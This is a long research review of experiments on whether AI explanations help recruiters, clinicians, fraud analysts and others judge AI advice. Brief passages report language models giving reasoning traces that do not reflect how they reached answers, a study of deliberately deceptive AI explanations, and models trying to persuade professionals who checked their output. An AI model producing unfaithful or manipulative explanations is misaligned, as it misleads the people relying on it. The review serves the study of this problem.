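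Radiologists who are susceptible to wrong advice can still do better with AI if the advice is usually good. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening. The rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds was no higher in the AI group, which suggests that readers were not missing more cancers overall. The trial did not test the effect of explaining the AI's advice to radiologists.

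### Recruiters

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, the largest test of explanations with recruitment professionals, Kalff and Simbeck rebuilt part of a real vendor's dashboard that ranked applicants for a job. The top applicant had an A grade despite matching fewer of the required skills than lower-ranked applicants, and nothing on the screen explained why. Each of the 410 HR managers, all based in Germany, assessed this dashboard and then a version with one added explanation, which was either the important features, a counterfactual or the general ranking criteria.

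All three explanations raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard's clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. To measure understanding, the researchers asked the managers to judge five statements, such as that the applicant in second place had more suitable skills. The managers could answer yes, no or that the dashboard didn't show it. The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation, with the managers grouped by how well they said they understood AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

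| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 to 2.48 | 2.75 to 2.95 | 1.98 to 3.35* |
| Counterfactual | 2.93 to 2.36* | 2.59 to 2.32 | 2.29 to 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 to 2.17* | 2.68 to 2.20* | 2.48 to 2.04* |

Only one of the nine groups improved significantly, and it had an unusually low starting score. Everyone first saw the same dashboard, but this group averaged 1.98 correct answers, while the other two groups with high AI literacy averaged 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck acknowledge that something may have distorted the result.

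The low start probably exaggerates the improvement but doesn't explain all of it. If this group had started at about 2.4, like the other two, it would still have gained almost one correct answer, and its final score was the highest in the table. A list of important features may therefore help some managers. But the group had only about 45 members, so another study would need to find the same improvement before employers could rely on it.

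Some of the decline in understanding could also have come from tiredness or boredom, because nobody saw the original dashboard twice. The managers did not choose applicants, and the researchers did not deliberately include wrong rankings. The study therefore measures whether HR managers can understand a dashboard with explanations, but not whether they rely on it too much.

Recruiters may gain more from new evidence about applicants. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes. The software asks follow-up questions, sets a short coding task for technical jobs and writes a report rating each required skill.

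The first experiment covered four technical jobs and 1,108 applicants who had completed the interview. Some recruiters saw each applicant's CV and a score for how well it matched the job. Others also saw the interview report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated difference was 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 34).

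In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to a process with or without the AI interview. Shortlisted applicants did 20 percentage points better when the process included the interview, but the confidence interval includes zero. About three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview did not complete it, so part of the difference may reflect who was willing to spend time on it. The process also moved some of the work of screening from the employer to the applicants.

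The report lets the recruiter check what a CV claims, which is closer to the kind of verification that Fok and Weld recommend, but it does not explain why the CV received its score. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview listed a required skill in which the software found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the software's judgements about whether applicants had shown any proficiency.

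But the report is also AI-generated, and recruiters may rely on it too much. They rarely used its link to the recording and transcript. The experiments did not measure how recruiters responded when a report was wrong, or how well the people hired did their jobs. They also covered only junior technical roles, where CVs tend to contain the least useful information. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the platform.

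### Fraud analysts

A fraud analyst already has a lot of evidence about each transaction, such as the addresses, the items and the card's history. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model's score and explanations add anything to that evidence. Three professional analysts reviewed real online purchases from a large merchant. They saw either the transaction data alone, the data with the model's fraud score, or both with an explanation from one of three post-hoc methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

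The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Comparing explained scores only with unexplained ones would have shown that the explanations helped, but not that the analysts were more accurate without the model.

The model's score may have been of little use because analysts mostly see the transactions the model is unsure about. In the merchant's system, the model automatically approves about 82% of transactions and rejects about 3%, and analysts mostly see the ones in between. An explanation can show what pushed an uncertain score up or down, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

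*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new transactions. In the first study, half of the transactions were fraudulent. The second used the real rate of 15% and let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. It also added two kinds of useless explanation, random and irrelevant. If analysts did equally well with those, the content of the real explanations could not be what helped them.

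The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of the money that mistakes would cost the merchant, which they call percent dollar regret:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate but blocked}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v \;+\; \sum_{\text{fraudulent but approved}} \alpha\,v}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}} (1+\lambda)\,v}$$

Here *v* is the value of a transaction, and λ is the customer's expected future value as a multiple of *v*. Blocking a legitimate purchase loses the sale with probability β and the customer's future value with probability δ. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs α times its value. The fraction compares the revenue lost through mistakes with the revenue from perfect decisions.

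Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 0.2, λ is 2 and α is 3. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase then costs the merchant $90, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. An analyst who wrongly blocks three such purchases costs the merchant $270, which is less than the cost of a colleague approving one fraudulent purchase.

With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions. The earlier advantage of explained scores over unexplained ones had disappeared. The reason is unclear because the researchers changed the fraud rate, the measure, the analysts' options and the number of transactions all at once. Both studies also depend on the same three people. The second is still a better guide to the merchant's decision because it more closely resembles the analysts' work.

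### What experience changes

Chen, Li and colleagues' *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. The trained tutors did better on only one of two measures: catching wrong AI advice and accepting right advice. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it was specific and recognised effort. The AI was wrong about four of the 20 examples in each set. Participants saw no AI answer, the answer alone, or the answer with written reasons, highlighted passages or both.

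| | Trained tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases the AI got wrong** | | |
| Participant wrong without AI | 52% | 54% |
| Participant wrong with the AI's answer | 66% | 76% |
| Participant wrong with the answer and written reasons | 75% | 80% |
| **Cases the AI got right** | | |
| Participant wrong with the AI's answer | 21% | 13% |
| Participant wrong with the answer and written reasons | 16% | 12% |

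The last two rows follow from the reported accuracy and overreliance. Without advice, people in both groups got about half of the cases that were difficult for the AI wrong, so the AI was not responsible for all of their mistakes. Its wrong answers added 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and about 22 to the online participants'. But the tutors also rejected more of the AI's right answers, and their overall accuracy when shown its answer was 70%, compared with 74% for the online participants. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 80% of the time.

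The tutors were more willing than the online participants to override the AI, but their training did not make them more accurate at this task. Without AI, they were right 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the online participants. The tutors' average age was 22, so the result may not apply to people with decades of experience.

Written reasons made participants more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They did not significantly improve accuracy, and they raised the average time per case from about 6 to more than 10 seconds. Highlighted passages also took longer to read, but did not significantly change overreliance.

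Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a larger difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians. About 21 clinicians each reviewed the records of four children. For two of the four, they used software that underlined behaviours relevant to autism, linked each behaviour to a diagnostic criterion and suggested a diagnosis. The software was wrong about two of the eight children in the study.

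When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. When the suggestion was correct, trainees were right 69% of the time and trained clinicians only 56%. The trained clinicians may have resisted the software's mistakes partly because they were less inclined to follow it. But the reported percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the trainees' score of zero is based on very few answers. Confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong.

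The larger studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues also had mixed results. Of the 11 that compared how often people followed the AI, four found that experts did so less often than novices and seven found no clear relationship. AI advice improved performance about equally for both groups in nine studies, more for novices in six and more for experts in two. Less experienced people often have more room to improve, which would also fit the insulin results.

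In two of the studies, experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Experts may also use explanations differently. In one study, explanations helped experts but not novices when the AI was uncertain. In another, however, experts who found explanations useful performed worse. An employer can't assume that senior staff will catch the software's mistakes, or that the people who value its explanations most are using them well.

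Knowing more about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the suggestions without added errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not prevent the errors from misleading physicians. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

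## Explanations written by language models

Both the tutors who judged praise and the online participants they were compared with followed wrong AI advice more often when it came with written reasons. A language model can produce such reasons for almost any recommendation. Suppose a recruiter's software displays this beside an applicant's name: "Recommended for nine years of relevant experience and the required certificate." That sentence could have been produced in several ways, some of which reveal much less than others about how the software reached its recommendation, even though the sentence reads like an account of that process.

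### Four texts that look alike on screen

| Text | How the software produces it | What can be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer | The steps may leave out what decided the answer |
| Summary of the trace | A model condenses those steps for the user | The summary may also misreport the steps |
| Reasons composed after the answer | A model receives the finished answer and writes an argument for it | The argument may have no connection with how the model reached the answer |
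| Narrated attributions | A language model turns another model's feature attributions into prose | The prose may misstate the attributions, or repeat ones that rest on a false input |

Users rarely see a full trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary, while DeepSeek R1 gives access to the trace. A recruiter who sees only a summary can't compare it with the original steps. Narrated attributions are easier to check because a reader can compare the prose with the numbers it describes. The paragraphs in JobMatchAI are close to narrated attributions, since a language model writes them from six factor scores.

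Reasons that a language model writes after its answer are more like a justification than an explanation, because they are arguments that the answer is right. These arguments may be good, and a recruiter may find them useful, but a rejected applicant who asks how the software affected the decision won't learn that from them.

### Whether a trace reflects the computation

A language model generates each piece of text from all the text before it, so a reasoning trace written before the answer influences that answer. Models also perform better on many tasks when they write a trace first. However, a trace can help a model reach an answer without being a record of how it did so.

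Palod and colleagues review evidence of two problems. First, models do not always base their answers on their traces, as Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 and other researchers had found from 2023 onwards. A model could write several paragraphs about an applicant's skills and still reject him because of his address. Second, correct traces and correct answers are only loosely correlated. Models can even reach right answers after traces that mean nothing to a human reader. So checking the trace for mistakes, such as a miscounted year of experience, can't prove whether the recommendation is right. Kambhampati co-wrote all three papers cited for this second problem, so the evidence for it comes largely from one research group.

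Readers have trouble noticing unfaithful explanations. In a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which the same review describes, people who saw explanations one at a time rated unfaithful and genuine ones equally trustworthy.

Developers can test the reasons a model gives by changing the input. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, who work at the bank BNY, did this with eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. They changed each factor and counted how often the output changed, which gave a score for necessity. They then retained the factor and counted how often the output stayed the same, which gave a score for sufficiency. Finally, they compared these scores with the order of importance in the model's own explanation, using Spearman's rank correlation:

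$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of factors and *d* is the difference between a factor's two ranks. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose a model lists five reasons for a recommendation, and the one it lists first was actually the fourth most important. If the other four are in the right order relative to each other, the correlation is 0.4.

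When the models made recommendations as advisers, their average correlations were slightly lower than that, at 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. In a second task, monitoring prompts, they were 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. The figure for necessity can be low even when an explanation is accurate, if two factors are each enough alone, as with the insurance claim that was both large and early. But that would not explain why sufficiency was low as well. An employer could run the same test on a vendor's product, since it requires only the inputs and outputs.

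### Written reasons and wrong answers

An unfaithful explanation might still help people notice a wrong answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian university entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, recruited online, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

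The paper reports each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these figures also give the share of wrong answers that people rejected:

$$\text{wrong answers rejected} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - \text{right answers accepted}$$

For people who saw only the answer, this is 2 × 53.8% − 60.9% = 46.7%.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | "False trust" |
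|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 47% | 54% | 47% |
| The reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% | 42% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% | 44% |
| Reasons for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% | 41% |

The paper also directly reports how often people accepted wrong answers, and those figures differ from the derived ones by little more than a percentage point.

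The last column shows false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of the answers people judged right that were wrong. They conclude that traces and one-sided reasons increase false trust, but on this definition it was highest among people who saw no explanation. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept 61 right and 53 wrong ones, so 46% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People with the trace would accept 76 right and 55 wrong ones, which is more wrong answers but a smaller share (42%).

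The differences in the third column are also too small to rule out chance. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so two groups could easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance. The experiment therefore does not establish that reasons for and against help people catch mistakes, or that one-sided reasons stop them from doing so. The evidence that the trace made people accept more of the right answers is stronger, because that difference is 15 points, but it is still borderline.

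Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They rated one-sided reasons as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the trace, even though a separate model had written the reasons afterwards. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Most of the answers that came with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

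*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with firmer results, on explanations written after the model had given its answer. The 320 participants, recruited online, predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. To help them, they were given predictions from GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

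The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy, although the researchers had expected persuasive ones to reduce it. But participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

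The participants also learned the correct answer after each of their 20 cases. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggested that explanations are more useful with this kind of feedback, but they did not improve accuracy here. Twenty cases may be too few for people to learn which reasons to distrust.

In hiring, another risk is that recruiters stop using their own knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, a 2025 experiment, asked 752 people recruited online to act as hiring managers with advice from a language model. Each CV had ratings for education, experience and personality fit. Personality fit represented what a manager learns by meeting an applicant, and it counted most in the formula that determined the right decision. Seeing the AI's reasoning increased participants' trust but made them use this knowledge less. In Grimon and Mills's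 trial, by contrast, a score without an explanation seems to have led social workers to pay more attention to facts the score did not cover.

All these explanations were meant to support the model's real answer. The MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial of deliberately deceptive explanations, which increased people's belief in false information and could be more persuasive than honest explanations.

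### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that is one of the closest parallels to a recruiter's work. At MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, 228 people screened 48 real proposals and made 3,002 decisions. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

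Screeners with AI were 19% more likely than those working alone to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions, whether they saw only the recommendation or written reasons as well. The written reasons increased agreement with the AI further but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did. Screeners agreed more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

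An earlier version of the analysis, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, found that screeners followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than recommendations without them on subjective criteria, but that the reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. This makes sense if people can check a factual claim against the proposal but have little basis for disputing a confident opinion. The results were similar for the 72 experts, who were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and the 156 community screeners.

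The AI's reasons sometimes prompted closer checking. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on its advice were more likely to overrule it, particularly if the advice came with a rationale. Boussioux said in an interview for the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that AI helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of experts. The experts examined its suggestions more critically but usually agreed in the end.

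Accounts of the experiment differ on whether people who saw the AI's written reasons made better decisions than people without AI. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes what appears to be a newer version, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. In both the 2025 paper and this newer version, written reasons made screeners more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone.

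Decisions did not improve when GPT-4 gave reasons. If most of its recommendations were right, and the reasons had increased agreement with right and wrong ones equally, decisions should have improved, as they did in the used-car experiment. The reasons therefore seem to have had more effect on wrong recommendations, which fits the increase in mistaken rejections. Mistaken rejections are also the hardest errors for an employer to detect. In the experiment, they could be detected only by comparing screeners' decisions with those of the panel, whose members may also have misjudged some proposals.

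### Physicians and the public

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared professionals with lay people. In two experiments, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images with various kinds of AI assistance. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), when the AI was right, explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other kinds of assistance. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with these explanations and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone.

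Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the explanations harmed physicians' decisions, but they did not help much. Their one benefit was that physicians' confidence corresponded better to whether they were right, which can help a doctor recognize when to ask for a second opinion or order a biopsy.

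University accounts of the study differ slightly on how well physicians resisted wrong advice. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong assistance did not mislead clinicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the effect of wrong advice fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that vague explanations were often the most convincing, and that people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before making their own assessment.

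Medical training does not always give this much protection. In the trial of 44 physicians who had taken a course on AI, serious errors in a language model's suggestions made their reasoning less accurate. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because a physician can check a claim about a skin lesion against the image, while a wrong step in a long clinical argument may be harder to spot. The trial also did not vary the explanations given with the wrong advice, so it can't show whether the written reasoning made the errors more convincing.

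Trials that test different explanation formats with professionals remain fairly small. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments. The radiologists received a diagnosis alone, the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The experiment was substantially larger than related ones, but the researchers still present it as a proof of concept.

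### Attributions turned into prose

Few recruiters or rejected applicants can read a chart of Shapley values, so developers have begun to use language models to describe the values in words. Marusich and colleagues cite research on one such system, XAIstories, in which members of the public found the descriptions more convincing than the original SHAP output in 93% of cases. The descriptions did not affect whether people agreed with the model's decisions, but they tended to give them a much better understanding of its reasoning, which helps someone who wants to know what lowered their score.

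A clearly written explanation may not help anyone judge the prediction. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use, calculated SHAP values for 60 forecasts and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 describe them. In earlier research, such descriptions had scored highly for clarity and coherence. The researchers then tested whether the descriptions helped with several tasks, using the same two language models in place of human readers. In each comparison below, the models saw the SHAP values both with and without the description.

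| Task | Correct without the description | Correct with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 42% | 39% |
| Predict how the forecast would respond to a changed input | 53% | 58% |
| Recognise a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95% | 98% |
| Recognise a forecast from false data as unreliable | 30% | 15% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. For that task, the researchers had altered the figures for earlier weeks so that consumption was unusually low in cold seasons and high in warm ones. The SHAP values correctly showed how the forecasting model used these false figures, and the descriptions presented the result as if it made sense. The language models were then half as likely to recognise that the forecast was unreliable.

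In another test, the researchers paired each forecast with a description from a different one. Accuracy was 46% with the wrong description, 48% with the right one and 45% with none. Confidence did not differ significantly between the right and wrong descriptions either.

No people took part, so these results show only a danger that researchers should test for in people. It could arise in the earlier hiring example, where the software wrongly converted applicant B's average grade to 0.9. A language model that received the attributions might write that B's "outstanding academic record" set B apart from A. That would accurately describe the calculation but make the false grade sound like a fact about the applicant.

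### Sources and contradictions

Some features of language models' answers help people reject wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But when the answers came with sources, people relied less on wrong answers and more appropriately on right ones.

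This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, and it supports linking B's grade to the transcript. But Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant sources or broken links would presumably not help.

Contradictions within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers. If an explanation gives an applicant's experience as nine years in one sentence and two in another, the recruiter has an obvious reason to check the CV. A vendor that edits its explanations to read smoothly could remove this warning without correcting the underlying mistake.

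Language models can also give different responses to the same input, so the recruiter could run the same application twice and compare the results. A difference would be a reason to look more closely, although matching results could contain the same error. Asking the model to defend its recommendation is riskier. In research described by the D^3 Institute at Harvard, when professionals tried to validate a model's output, the model sometimes tried to persuade them to accept it.

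## Interfaces that make people check the recommendation

Sources help a recruiter catch a mistake only if she opens them. A recommendation usually appears with its explanation, so she can accept both without reading the application closely. Designers have tried to prevent this by delaying the recommendation, leaving it out, or showing her where the evidence conflicts.

| Design | What the recruiter sees, in order | Mistake it should prevent | Main cost |
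|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The application, then the recommendation once she has recorded her own answer | Accepting advice without forming a view | She has to judge every case herself |
| Evidence for each option | The application, then the case for inviting and the case for rejecting | Considering only the option the software favours | More reading, and no advice to follow when the software is right |
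| Similar past cases | The application, then comparable applicants and how they turned out | Holding on to a mistaken first impression | The employer needs past cases with known outcomes |
| Abstention | A recommendation for some applicants and none for others | Following advice that has little basis | She gets no help with the remaining cases |
| Advice split by source | The overall recommendation beside separate assessments of, say, the CV and a test | Missing a conflict between the sources | Agreement can look like proof |
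| Several models | Recommendations from several models | Relying on the quirks of one model | A unanimous mistake is harder to resist |
| Cues | Things to look for, without an answer | Overlooking part of the application | The wording may hint at an answer |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Forced pauses, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, come from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives three examples: checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such pauses with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Some make people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, so a recruiter who has already recorded "reject" will at least notice when the software recommends "invite". Others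 hold information back.

Participants in the 2021 study relied significantly less on wrong advice with forcing functions than with ordinary explanations, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The benefit was also greatest for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, though an employer would probably most want to help the staff who don't.

Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They did particularly badly with people with a low need for cognition.

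Another approach is to give only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more. In tasks like these, a full explanation lets people check the answer directly, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments, so hiding half of it gives them less to check the answer with.

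Deciding first may also make people stick to a wrong answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked participants to answer before seeing any advice. When that answer was wrong and a single AI gave the right one, participants switched in only 36% to 59% of cases, depending on the task. No participant saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much of this reluctance came from answering first.

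The time needed is a more obvious problem. A recruiter can't record her own answer for each of 2,400 applications, although she could do it for the 30 people near the cut-off. One researcher suggests in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) that professionals in high-stakes work may be more willing than consumers to put up with the extra effort.

### Evidence without a recommendation

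Tim Miller, who surveyed research on how people explain things, has proposed replacing recommendations with "evaluative AI", in which the software gives evidence for and against each option and the person reaches the conclusion. In Mishra and colleagues' summary, this approach treats an explanation as evidence to weigh rather than as support for a conclusion the system has already reached.

Ordinary explanations leave out the alternatives. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) gives the example of a system that recommends a treatment because it relieves three symptoms but does not mention that other treatments relieve some of them too. In the earlier hiring example, an evaluative display would show A's greater experience beside B's better grade and skills, and leave the choice to the recruiter. In the experiment with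 exam questions, written reasons for and against an answer did not clearly help people catch mistakes, but the participants also saw the AI's answer.

*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested a display of this kind with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists. The doctors looked for broken vertebrae in 18 difficult X-rays and recorded their diagnoses. They then saw two heat maps, one supporting each possible diagnosis, and decided again. The researchers call the protocol judicial because the doctor hears both sides and then rules. Experienced doctors became more accurate on complex cases, though the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Less experienced doctors benefited less, possibly because comparing two maps was too demanding.

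Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, used similar past cases in a protocol they call frictional because it deliberately adds effort to the decision. Ten specialist orthopaedists and six in training diagnosed 18 spinal X-rays. After each first diagnosis, the software found the two most similar X-rays with the same diagnosis and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. The X-ray with the opposite diagnosis was meant to raise the question, "what if you were wrong?"

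The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses. They corrected 11 of the 61 that were wrong at first and introduced five new mistakes, so accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the trainees did, yet the trainees rated the similar cases as more useful.

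Of the six studies that tested safety in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, only the two that used these protocols had positive results. But neither protocol gave doctors a recommendation, so the doctors had no wrong recommendation to resist. Both studies also compared the doctors' diagnoses only with their own unaided ones, so they don't show whether the doctors would have done better or worse with ordinary advice.

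A less drastic option is to keep the recommendation and add material for checking it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that giving clinicians reference images to compare with the scan in front of them can improve their performance. Recruiters have fewer useful references because, without outcomes for rejected applicants, similar past cases would mostly show whom earlier recruiters preferred.

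### Software that sometimes stays silent

A system that abstains gives no recommendation in some cases, ideally those where its advice would probably be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstaining affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 participants, recruited online, made eight personal finance decisions, each with four or five options, two of which were equally good.

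One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when it judged its advice useful, and twice saw the message "No advice available." For the last two decisions, both groups received advice to switch to a good option they had not chosen.

| Participants | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes abstained |
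|---|---|---|
| The 30% who rated their financial expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two kinds of participant, although the fall among the less confident was not significant by itself. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own opinion. People who consider themselves experts tire of this and welcome abstention, while others lose help they wanted. They cite research in hospitals where radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI advice because they found it too demanding.

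All the advice in the experiment was good, so the results don't show whether people would catch mistakes in it. Participants who had already chosen a good option gained nothing by switching to the other one, though an exploratory analysis suggests that abstention also increased acceptance where the advice would have improved the decision. The comparison may be biased in favour of abstention, because on two earlier decisions the AI that always gave advice told people who had already chosen a good option to switch to the other one. This may have irritated confident participants.

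The researchers chose at random which recommendations to withhold, which isolates people's reaction to the silences. Acceptance rose among the confident participants even though the silences had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. A vendor could therefore use silences that filter out no mistakes to make its product more persuasive to senior staff. Before buying such a product, an employer should ask how often the withheld recommendations would have been wrong.

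### Showing where the advice conflicts

When software combines several sources into one recommendation, the recruiter can't see whether they conflicted. A weak CV and an excellent test result might produce the same "invite" as two good results. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, showing separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications did not help participants reject wrong advice. Those who saw them overrode 35.8% of it, compared with 41.9% among those who saw only the combined recommendation.

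The whole change came from cars on which the two assessments agreed. For those cars, people overrode 25% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%, and followed 80% of right advice, up from 70.8%. The agreement was weak confirmation because both assessments came from the same language model and could share its mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice. This would remove the false reassurance, but it would help people catch mistakes only if the software is wrong more often when its sources conflict. The researchers deliberately prevented that pattern in their experiment.

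Models can also give conflicting advice. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five simple models, each of which was right in 35 of the 50 test cases. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read each model's prediction and explanation in turn, and then gave a final answer.

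Three models were better than one for predicting income (average accuracy of 73.7% compared with 70.6%) and dating (median accuracy of 68% compared with 64%). The difference for reoffending was not significant. Five models did not improve on three in any task. When the five split three to two, participants were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

The next table covers participants who saw three models, in cases where their first answer differed from the majority's. It reports relative AI reliance (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) and relative self-reliance (right first answers kept despite wrong advice).

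| Task | Relative AI reliance: models unanimous | Relative AI reliance: models split | Relative self-reliance: models unanimous | Relative self-reliance: models split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
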